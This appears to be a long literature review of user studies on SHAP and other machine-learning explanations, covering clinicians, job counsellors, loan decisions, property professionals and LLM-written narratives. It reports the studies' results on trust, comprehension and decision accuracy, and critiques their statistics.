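Suppose a surgeon plans to order four units of blood and the system recommends two. The surgeon would order three units with a weight of advice of 0.50, and about 2.5 with a weight of 0.73. The lower order is better if the patient needs two units, but worse if the patient needs four.

The study's abstract reports how far clinicians accepted the advice, but it gives no accuracy results and mentions no cases of wrong advice. The rise in the weight of advice therefore shows that the explanation was persuasive, but it doesn't show that decisions improved. A stronger test would mix good and bad recommendations, as the sepsis simulation did with safe and unsafe doses, and check whether the clinical explanation raised acceptance of only the good ones.

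The comparison also doesn't show that words work better than SHAP, because the clinicians who read the clinical explanation had the SHAP output too. Nobody saw the clinical explanation without SHAP. If that version had produced a weight of advice of 0.73, SHAP would have added nothing to the words. If it had produced 0.62, the words and SHAP would each have added about 0.12. If it had produced 0.50, the words would have helped only when clinicians could connect them to the SHAP values. A hospital choosing between a SHAP chart and a written explanation would need to know which is true.

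A clinical explanation can also add medical arguments that aren't in the SHAP values. For example, it might mention that an anaemic patient has little blood to spare, which is a reason to order more blood whatever the model calculated. That could reasonably persuade a doctor who understands the model no better than before. Some of the effect may also come from having more to read. The second fraud study tested this with irrelevant explanations, but this study didn't.

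### Cancer risk in charts and in sentences

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effects of an explanation's content and its format. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes one feature to a baseline value, keeps the others as they are, and counts the change in the prediction as that feature's contribution.

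One fictional patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion and trouble swallowing. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old woman who didn't smoke. The patient's risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points without the trouble swallowing, by 28.7 points if she were 40, and by 22.1 points without the indigestion.

These three contributions add up to 81.6 points, far more than the whole risk. The features strengthen each other's effects, so taking away any one of them removes most of the risk, and occlusion counts the shared part several times. SHAP divides the shared part among the features so that the contributions add up correctly. However, an occlusion value is the direct answer to a what-if question, the kind people kept getting wrong with SHAP charts.

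The researchers tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half of the participants saw occlusion charts and half saw the occlusion values as a list of sentences. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher they rated occlusion than SHAP charts, with an asterisk for differences that were statistically significant:

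| Compared with SHAP charts | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occlusion explanations | 0.45* | 0.58* | 0.44* | 0.38* |
| Occlusion charts | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57* |
| Occlusion sentences | 0.80* | 0.67* | 0.46* | 0.23 |

Members of the public seem to have preferred the text rather than the occlusion method. They rated the occlusion sentences 1.06 points above the occlusion charts, but when both methods appeared as charts, they felt they understood them about equally well. If we looked only at the first row, we would conclude instead that people prefer occlusion because it's simpler.

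The students' ratings don't fit this account as well. They found occlusion charts and sentences about equally understandable, and they trusted occlusion charts more than SHAP charts. Content may have mattered more to them, although the study had too few students to measure these differences precisely. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, which describes the public's ratings better than the students'.

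The researchers didn't show participants SHAP values in sentences because they couldn't see how to write a version that was both faithful to SHAP and easy to follow. They also described the two methods differently in the instructions. They explained an occlusion percentage as the change in risk if the feature changed to its baseline value, but described SHAP as giving an "indicative importance only", aggregated over combinations of other features' values. Some participants may have disliked that description more than the chart below it.

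The ratings also overstate how much people understood. Most participants could find the largest percentage in an explanation but didn't know what it measured. At the end of each case, they chose the meaning of the percentages from four options, so someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. With SHAP, a typical member of the public had about a 32% chance of being right, and a typical student 24%. With occlusion, the figures were 24% and 39%, and the overall difference between the methods wasn't significant. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of the four cases.

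### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians often prefer SHAP to other types of explanation when they compare them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a planned early-warning system for heart failure. Each saw a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactual explanations and an Anchors rule for the same patient. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and the researchers suggest making it the default view, with more detail available for those who want it.

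Participants liked the bars and colours because they gave a quick overview. They wanted the chart to include normal ranges for the laboratory values, and some wanted to see how the values had changed over time. These requests are sensible, because knowing that a patient's potassium has risen since last week is more useful to a cardiologist than knowing the size of its SHAP value.

But seven of the 15 were confused about part of the chart, such as what a SHAP value is, until the interviewer explained it. Ten said the explanation matched their clinical judgement. One noted that the top feature, a blood marker of heart strain, was what they would have guessed. The study included only one patient, so we can't tell whether clinicians would have liked SHAP as much if it had put an unexpected feature at the top, which is when an explanation could be most useful.

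A preferred chart could also mislead. In the interviews, one cardiologist said they would consider the SHAP chart when choosing drug doses, although SHAP values can't show what a different dose would do. Haas and colleagues asked about intended uses like this one but didn't have anyone make a treatment decision.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other methods of explaining predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Haas and colleagues report that SHAP was the favourite in this study too, apparently because it seemed simple.

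*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* was a larger study and came a little closer to measuring behaviour. In it, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five invented patients at high risk of getting worse. They listed the five features that best indicated the risk, then saw three types of explanation in random order and could revise the list after each one. The feature attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, scores features relative to a baseline.

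| Average response | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the model (−2 to 2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I understood the explanation (−2 to 2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The clinicians rated attributions highest and changed their lists most after seeing them. But the attribution charts showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other types, so they gave clinicians more features to reconsider. Clinicians could also have changed their lists because they had looked at the patient's data again. When they rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

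A clinician who changes a list of features may not change a patient's care, either. The researchers had told the clinicians that every patient was at high risk, so the clinicians never had to decide whether the model was right. Their views on layout are more directly useful. Of the 39 clinicians, 30 wanted to see only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation together.

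### SHAP values turned into prose

Writing a clinical explanation for every patient would take too long, but a large language model can produce one in seconds. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced short narratives based on SHAP values, and over 90% of the members of the public surveyed found them convincing. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), people who read these narratives also did much better on an objective test about the model's reasoning than people who saw the raw SHAP output. But the narratives didn't change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's.

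That is a real gain in comprehension, but it doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested newer language models with 128 people. Everyone saw seven explanation charts, once without text and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the charts used SHAP. One explained a single patient's risk of death, and the other was a beeswarm plot, which shows the SHAP values for many cases as dots.

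| Rating (1 to 5) | Chart only | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| I trust the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

People felt they understood the beeswarm plot least, and the text raised their rating of it by 0.41 points from 3.11. Those who rarely used explanation tools gained the most overall. The researchers didn't test whether anyone had understood the charts correctly, and they acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, like the one in the lending study.

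The texts also did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had told the language model to present the explanation as decision support and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For instance, the text for a chart about faulty circuit boards said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that would make many people trust the prediction more, even if they still couldn't understand the chart.

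Truss and colleagues found that people whose sense of understanding rose more also gained more trust, and that the rise in their sense of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Each measure was a single rating, and people gave the two ratings one after the other, so a generally good impression of the text could have raised both.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with a language model's text increased their trust in predictions about heartbeats. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 rated the same combined reports, so we don't know whether a SHAP chart alone would have done as well.

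### Whether the prose improves decisions

The best evidence on decisions comes from a study of explanations that weren't based on SHAP. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether pupils would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o, a language model, also predicted each outcome. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation that it wrote.

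Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive version slowed people down and didn't make them follow the prediction any more often than the neutral one did.

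A text based on SHAP might do better than GPT-4o's explanations, because it describes how a separate model reached its prediction. GPT-4o generated reasons for its own answer, and readers had no feature attributions to check them against. But a fluent text based on SHAP could be just as persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested prose based on SHAP with language models instead of people. In one task, two language models estimated how far off each prediction of a household's weekly electricity use was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the prediction model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a text describing this information. The difference wasn't significant.

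The text didn't improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks. When the researchers gave the prediction model unusual data, the text seemed to make the judges worse at recognising unreliable predictions, because it offered plausible reasons for them. This possible harm is worth testing next, but the judges were language models, which may not react to an explanation as a doctor or loan officer would.

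### Errors the prose can add

A SHAP chart can confuse readers even when its numbers are right, and a written explanation based on the chart can introduce errors. For example, a language model might describe a good credit history as a reason for refusing a loan when the SHAP value for credit history shows that it lowered the predicted risk.

Developers can catch some of these errors automatically. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the factual claims from a narrative, so that software can compare them with the SHAP values. But the model that wrote the narrative may also add assumptions about why a feature matters. If it writes that a long loan is risky because the borrower's circumstances may change, the SHAP values can't confirm or contradict that explanation.

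A narrative can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which an applicant was refused a 48-month loan. According to the narrative, the main reason was the length of the loan, and approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average. The applicant could easily conclude that an 18-month loan would be approved, but neither the SHAP value nor the average supports that.

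The quality of the prose can also depend on who the applicant is. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education. Some prompts included the person's protected characteristics, such as sex or age, some left them out, and some switched one. The prediction models didn't use these characteristics, so switching one didn't change the SHAP values.

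The texts still changed, and when the prompt included the characteristic, people from groups that have historically faced discrimination sometimes got less explanation or a more negative description of their case. Leaving the characteristic out mostly solved this. But some language models also made plausible but false statements about particular feature values that might be more common among women or older applicants. Those errors remained until the researchers used a more accurate language model.

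## Job counsellors: how prior beliefs shape the use of SHAP

Professionals who decide cases usually have views about which facts matter, and may compare a SHAP explanation with those views before accepting it. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) studied how this comparison affects the confidence of job counsellors at a public employment agency in Europe.

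When someone there registers as unemployed, a counsellor has to rate their risk of long-term unemployment (at least a year out of work involuntarily) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's rating first. The model used 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and 6 about the job centre. Counsellors could keep or replace its rating, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

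The researchers randomly chose three of the six centres, where 79 counsellors saw SHAP explanations alongside the model's score. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the score. About 45,000 people registered at the six centres during the trial.

The explanation for a high rating named the six features that raised the risk most, and the explanation for a low rating named the six that lowered it most. A medium rating came with three of each. So a counsellor who saw a high rating was not shown any features that lowered the risk.

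Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) reported in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that, on average, SHAP slightly increased counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Wan and colleagues looked for larger effects that the average might hide.

### From a belief to a confidence rating

They propose that SHAP encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Their data support some steps of this account better than others:

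| Proposed step | Evidence in the trial |
|---|---|
| A counsellor believes that a few facts, such as age, strongly affect unemployment | Inferred from counsellors' final ratings |
| The counsellor reads the listed features as causes of unemployment, although they only explain the model's rating | None |
| The counsellor notices whether the list fits those beliefs | None, because the researchers counted the matches themselves |
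| A good fit leaves the counsellor more confident than a poor one | Confidence ratings with and without SHAP |
| Uneven confidence leads to worse or less fair decisions | None in this paper |

The last step matters most in practice. Suppose two jobseekers are equally likely to stay unemployed, but the explanation for one fits the counsellor's beliefs better. The counsellor may feel more certain about that person and offer them the only place on a training course.

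The researchers inferred the counsellors' prior beliefs instead of asking about them. They used a statistical method to find the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, receiving a social integration subsidy, and having left a job because the contract ended. But counsellors gave those ratings after seeing the model's rating, which they could keep. Five of the seven features are also among the nine that best predicted the model's ratings in a later paper on the same trial. Some of the seven may therefore reflect the model's ratings rather than the counsellors' prior beliefs.

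The researchers then compared cases where SHAP listed at least four of the seven features with cases where it listed none. For the centres without SHAP, they used the features it would have listed. These averages come from their regression:

| Features that match | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

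Wan and colleagues emphasise the 0.28-point gap between the two differences, which they describe as a relative increase in confidence when the explanation matches. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row, where SHAP listed none of the expected features and made counsellors less confident. When it listed many of them, counsellors' confidence barely changed. The gap therefore seems to reflect doubt about unfamiliar explanations more than unwarranted confidence from familiar ones.

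Cases with no match also seem to have been rare. When the researchers compared cases with four or more matches to cases with two or fewer, the gap shrank to 0.03 points.

SHAP increased confidence in one group, counsellors who raised the model's rating after seeing at least two features that usually led counsellors to raise ratings. Their confidence rose by 0.18 points, whereas SHAP lowered confidence by 0.09 points when counsellors raised the rating but the list had none of these features. However, the researchers counted a feature as a match whether it had raised or lowered the model's estimate of risk. When a counsellor raised a low rating, every listed feature had lowered that estimate, so in some of these matches the counsellor and the model may have disagreed about the feature's effect.

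The p-values also look too small. The researchers tested their results by reshuffling individual assessments, but they had assigned SHAP to whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled centres couldn't give a p-value below 0.05. The paper reports several results as significant at 0.01. Comparing cases within each centre removes some differences, such as one centre's counsellors being more cautious in general, but it can't rule out that counsellors at the three SHAP centres would have reacted differently to unusual cases even without SHAP.

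### When the model and the counsellors disagreed about graduates

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) checked the ratings against what had happened to the jobseekers by December 2021, focusing on college education. The model tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors without SHAP tended to lower the model's rating for graduates.

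Among 5,728 high-risk predictions, final assessments were about 14 percentage points less accurate with SHAP when college education was one of the listed features, and 3.5 points less accurate when it wasn't. The researchers think the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagreed with and away from everything else about the person.

The confidence ratings don't fit the earlier account well. Counsellors who kept a high rating when SHAP listed college education were about 0.17 points more confident than those who kept one without seeing SHAP. If a mismatch always caused doubt, they should have been less confident. Perhaps the explanation convinced some of them.

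These results also depend on the period. People who registered in early 2020 were looking for work during the pandemic, when earlier patterns of unemployment may not have held. The researchers limit their conclusion to the time of the trial.

### What people learn from an explanation

A counsellor who sees hundreds of explanations might also change their beliefs. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested this in two experiments, the first with LIME and the second with SHAP.

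In the first study, 607 people recruited online decided whether to invest money with borrowers. An investor doubled the stake if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. Everyone saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive the person was. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction, then judged the first ten borrowers again without help. In the middle stage, half the participants also saw LIME bars.

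At first, people relied most on agreeableness. The SHAP bars showed that the model hardly used it. The model relied mainly on competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted in favour. While people could see the bars, they gave agreeableness 45% less weight in their decisions and more than tripled the weight of competitiveness.

After the bars disappeared, competitiveness still had about two and a half times its original weight, but agreeableness returned to roughly where it had started. Predictions without bars caused no significant lasting change. Bauer and colleagues interpret the difference between the two traits as confirmation bias, because people had already been suspicious of competitive borrowers and the bars supported that suspicion. A tiny bar may also be less memorable than a long red one, or people may reasonably have taken it to mean only that other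 traits were more useful to this model.

The explanations made people's decisions worse:

| Stage | Correct decisions, prediction only | Correct decisions, prediction and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After help ended | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The model was right about 69% of the time, so people would have done better by following it. When it predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with LIME bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without bars. But the prediction already reflected competitiveness, so anyone who rejected it because of the red bar was counting the same trait twice. The most competitive borrowers repaid nearly as often as the others (77.4% against 79.8%).

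An earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), reports that beliefs changed mainly among people who thought the model was at least 75% accurate. Even they did not permanently abandon their prior belief about agreeableness.

### Professionals who saw SHAP values

The second experiment measured beliefs more directly. In it, 153 people from the German property industry estimated prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Participants used sliders to show how much they thought each feature added to or subtracted from the price, before and after a round in which some of them had help.

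People's estimates of a feature's contribution changed by an average of €166 with no help, €165 with the model's price, and €299 with both the price and SHAP values. Seeing the price alone made almost no difference, so the additional change came from the SHAP explanations.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each SHAP value pulled on a person's final belief. A pull of 0.30 means that a SHAP value €100 higher went with a final belief €30 higher:

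| Original belief | Pull when SHAP had the opposite sign | Pull when SHAP had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

People learned from SHAP values that contradicted them, only less. The difference was clear for confident beliefs but not statistically significant for the rest.

Bauer and colleagues call this irrational because someone following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, would give new evidence the same weight whether or not it was welcome. That is true only if the person knows how reliable the source is. If an agent has good reason to believe that a balcony raises the price of a home, and a model's prediction falls because of one, the agent should wonder whether the model is faulty. Some unevenness is therefore sensible. We can't tell from the experiment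 whether people were more uneven than they should have been, especially since they got no feedback on the model's performance.

People also applied their new beliefs in a city where they might not hold. In the last task, participants priced an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, SHAP had linked a high share of Green voters with higher prices. For a Chemnitz district with few Green voters, people who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600. The two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

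### Health professionals who agreed or disagreed with a model

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) report both benefits of explanations and signs of confirmation bias. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. For the first five patients, participants saw a model's recommendation and severity score. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

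| Median time per decision | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the model | 48 s | 38 s |
| Decision went against the model | 61 s | 84 s |

The researchers see the quicker agreement (p = 0.04) as a possible sign of confirmation bias, with the explanation reassuring people about a decision they had already made. But they acknowledge that the explanations always came second, so people could have been faster because they had practised or were losing interest. The researchers also didn't record what anyone thought before seeing the model's advice. People took longer to disagree, which might mean that explanations made them reflect, but the increase in time wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17).

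The study included two patients to test whether participants would overrule bad advice. For both, the model wrongly recommended discharge because it accounted only for COVID-19 and not for complications of cancer treatment. Eight of the 23 participants (35%) overruled it when they saw only the score, and 12 (52%) did when they also saw the explanation. This is encouraging, but each condition had only one such patient, and the error may have been easier to spot for one patient than for the other.

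After seeing explanations, 52% of participants rated the tool higher for help with cases where they felt unsure, and 22% rated it lower (p = 0.056). Wysocki and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped less experienced staff learn about the subject. This seems too strong, because they didn't test anyone's knowledge, and less experienced staff had already found the tool more helpful with the score alone.

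With explanations, 35% of participants rated the model's agreement with them as less reassuring, and 22% rated it as more reassuring. The researchers suggest that some ratings may have fallen because the model's reasons differed from participants' own. Job counsellors similarly lost confidence when their lists contained nothing they expected.

### When agreement is evidence

An expert who becomes less confident because a model's reasons look wrong may be using the explanation as intended. If a model rates a jobseeker as high risk because of a mistyped date of birth, a counsellor who notices the odd reason should doubt the rating. Experts seem to want this kind of check. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, child welfare experts were less interested in how machine learning works than in why a model's prediction differed from what they expected.

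The counsellors' beliefs about graduates contained some useful information. Without SHAP, when counsellors overruled a high-risk prediction in which college education was a main feature, they were about 27 percentage points more accurate than when they overruled other high-risk predictions. With SHAP, the advantage was only about 5 points. They would still have done better on average to keep the model's rating, but they apparently used what they knew about graduates less well after SHAP drew attention to it. Because counsellors chose which cases to overrule, we can't be sure that SHAP caused the change. Wan and colleagues accept that conflict could improve decisions if people know something the model doesn't, but they say an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will.

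Whether a match should raise someone's confidence depends on how often the explanation also matches when the model is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 high-risk predictions are right. Here are two counsellors with different beliefs:

| How often the explanation matches the counsellor's beliefs | Predictions that are right when it matches | Predictions that are right when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| For 70% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones | 90% | 63% |
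| For 60% of both | 80% | 80% |

The first counsellor should be more confident after a match and less confident after a mismatch. The second should ignore both, because a match is not evidence of whether the prediction is right.

A counsellor who has spent years seeing which jobseekers find work could be in the first position, especially if the model's errors tend to come with strange reasons. The second position is likely if the counsellor's belief is false, if the explanations list the same few features for almost everyone, or if the counsellor picked up the belief from the model's earlier explanations, as the property professionals did. In that last case, agreement between the belief and a new explanation only repeats the model's earlier output. And if a counsellor has already judged a jobseeker to be high risk because of age, seeing age on the list shows that the model used the same fact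 but adds no second reason to worry.

Two explanations of the same model don't independently support each other. One participant in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) misread a curve as showing that the number of loans had helped the current prediction, then took that feature's absence from a counterfactual explanation as confirmation.

There is little direct evidence on which kind of counsellor is more common. Weerts and colleagues compared SHAP values with the expectations of other students, not of the people making the judgements. A better test would record a counsellor's own rating and reasons before showing the model's, then check whether predictions are right more often when the SHAP explanation matches the counsellor's reasons.

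*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that add to what they can already do. For job counsellors, that might mean highlighting a fact they tend to overlook rather than the jobseeker's age. But if age was the main reason for the rating, counsellors would no longer learn that from the explanation.

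## Loan decisions with SHAP and other explanations, and what pooled studies show

People who benefit little from a SHAP chart might benefit more from another kind of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared SHAP with three alternatives by asking 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications. On average, participants reported little experience with approving loans.

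Each application had 11 features, including income and credit history. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. One group worked without AI. The other five groups saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy on test data (83%). One of the five got no explanation, and the others each got one of these:

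- SHAP bars for all 11 features
- an Anchors if-then rule
- the three most similar applications in the training data, with the model's prediction for each
- three counterfactual versions of the application

### When people followed the model

The model was right about only five of the eight applications, because the researchers wanted to see how people handled its mistakes. This table averages the results over all the groups that saw its predictions:

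| Model's prediction | Applications | Followed the model | Correct decisions | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 21% | 3.4 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 28% | 3.5 |

People followed about 77% of the model's wrong predictions and 70% of its correct ones. They made the right decision 52% of the time, but would have reached 62.5% if they had always followed the model.

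The displayed confidence probably contributed to this. The model was right about two of the four applications where its confidence was high and three of the four where it was low. The odds that participants followed a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high, and they found those decisions easier. They couldn't tell that high confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. It may be a better guide in practice, because the researchers picked these applications to include many wrong predictions.

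### Whether counterfactuals worked better than SHAP

The researchers had expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions. They concluded that it didn't raise accuracy but that counterfactual explanations did. The estimates themselves are almost the same (the 95% intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors):

| Explanation | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p-value |
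|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.40 (1.03–1.92) | 0.035 |
| Counterfactual | 1.48 (1.08–2.02) | 0.015 |

Cau and Spano had set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and neither result meets it. The estimates are so close that the experiment gives no good reason to think counterfactuals improved accuracy more than SHAP did. The paper also describes the group without AI as its baseline, so both odds ratios probably include the effect of seeing the AI's prediction.

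A later analysis separated the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. If we read the coefficients in the usual way, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and left them almost unchanged (a factor of about 1.0) when it was right. On that reading, counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions without making them more likely to reject correct ones.

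The paper instead says that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions and made those decisions easier. But the coefficients behind this compare the effect of counterfactuals on correct predictions with their effect on wrong ones. People could have produced the reliance result just by following fewer wrong predictions, which would fit the accuracy figures better.

Either way, this needs a new experiment, because the researchers looked at several explanations and outcomes after their main tests. Each group also had only about 48 people, and each person saw three wrong predictions.

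Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP (p = 0.015). Clinicians have often preferred SHAP too. The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or difficulty, although their layout was nearly the same as that of the counterfactuals.

### People who enjoy difficult thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Cau and Spano measured it with a six-item questionnaire and split participants into high and low groups. Among people who saw explanations, the two groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47), although Cau and Spano had expected the high group to make better use of explanations.

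Both groups said the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. The researchers had expected the low group to put the explanation last.

In a follow-up, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the same researchers combined some of the existing loan data with data from an earlier experiment on choosing job candidates, for a total of 242 people. They compared local explanations, such as SHAP bars for one applicant, with "model-centric" explanations, which are meant to describe the model's behaviour more generally. For the loans, the model-centric explanation was the Anchors rule, which makes the comparison less clear because an Anchors rule also starts from a single applicant.

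When the model was right, people did better with local explanations and with high displayed confidence. The regression coefficients imply these chances of a correct decision:

| Displayed confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

This analysis covers only cases where the model's prediction was correct, so any explanation that leads people to follow the model more often will also make them more accurate. It also leaves out people who saw the prediction without an explanation, so it can't show whether SHAP was better than no explanation.

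When the model made a wrong prediction with low confidence, the effect of local explanations did seem to depend on need for cognition. The explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the model's mistake and people with a high need more likely to (p = 0.041 for the difference).

The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's text and regression table disagree. In the text, copying fell from 28% to 11% in the low group and rose from 17% to 24% in the high group. The regression table implies a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%, at least for the job candidates. The table's figures seem more plausible, since 72% of people copied the model's low-confidence mistake in the original loan results. This is weak evidence for giving different charts to different people, because it comes from only 133 decisions and need for cognition had no effect in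 the first paper.

### Examples with known outcomes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) got better results with examples. Most of their 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

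Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases while thinking aloud, with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a LIME bar chart or a text with highlighted words. For the other eight, it was two similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

| Accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
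| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With the prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With the prediction and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The model was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people with examples did better than either they or the model did alone. We can see where the advantage came from by adding up the published counts for both tasks:

| First answer | Model's prediction | Correct in the end, LIME | Correct in the end, examples |
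|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

With LIME, people abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that these explanations increased over-reliance. But the comparison was with people working alone, so some or all of the harm could have come from seeing the wrong prediction rather than the explanation. Comparing LIME with examples is fairer because people saw predictions with both, but the sample was small and the researchers call the numbers exploratory.

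### Why the examples may have helped

From what participants said aloud, the researchers identified three ways in which people came to override the model:

- They already had a strong opinion about the answer.
- They disagreed with how the model seemed to treat a feature.
- They noticed a sign that this particular prediction was unreliable.

The researchers argue that LIME interfered with the first by drawing people's attention to features they might otherwise have ignored and making them doubt their own judgement. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. When people had no strong opinion and couldn't find anything wrong with the explanation, they tended to accept the prediction.

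Examples left people freer to think about the case first and also showed when the model was unreliable. If the model had been wrong about two similar people, participants had good reason to doubt its prediction for the current case.

This warning appears to account for most of the advantage. People with examples made 78 decisions where the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both examples, and people gave the right answer in 20. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), not much better than the 16 out of 78 (21%) with LIME. In this experiment, the model was never wrong about both examples when its prediction for the current case was right, so the warning never misled anyone.

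A SHAP chart can't provide this kind of warning because it doesn't show what happened in similar cases. The examples in the loan experiment couldn't either, since they showed the model's predictions but not the true outcomes. This may be why the examples had no measurable effect.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some also saw SHAP highlighting on the photograph, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with SHAP highlighting. They left out the true answers and the model's predictions for the similar photographs so that these wouldn't contain more information than SHAP.

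| Explanation | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | Switched to correct advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| SHAP | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
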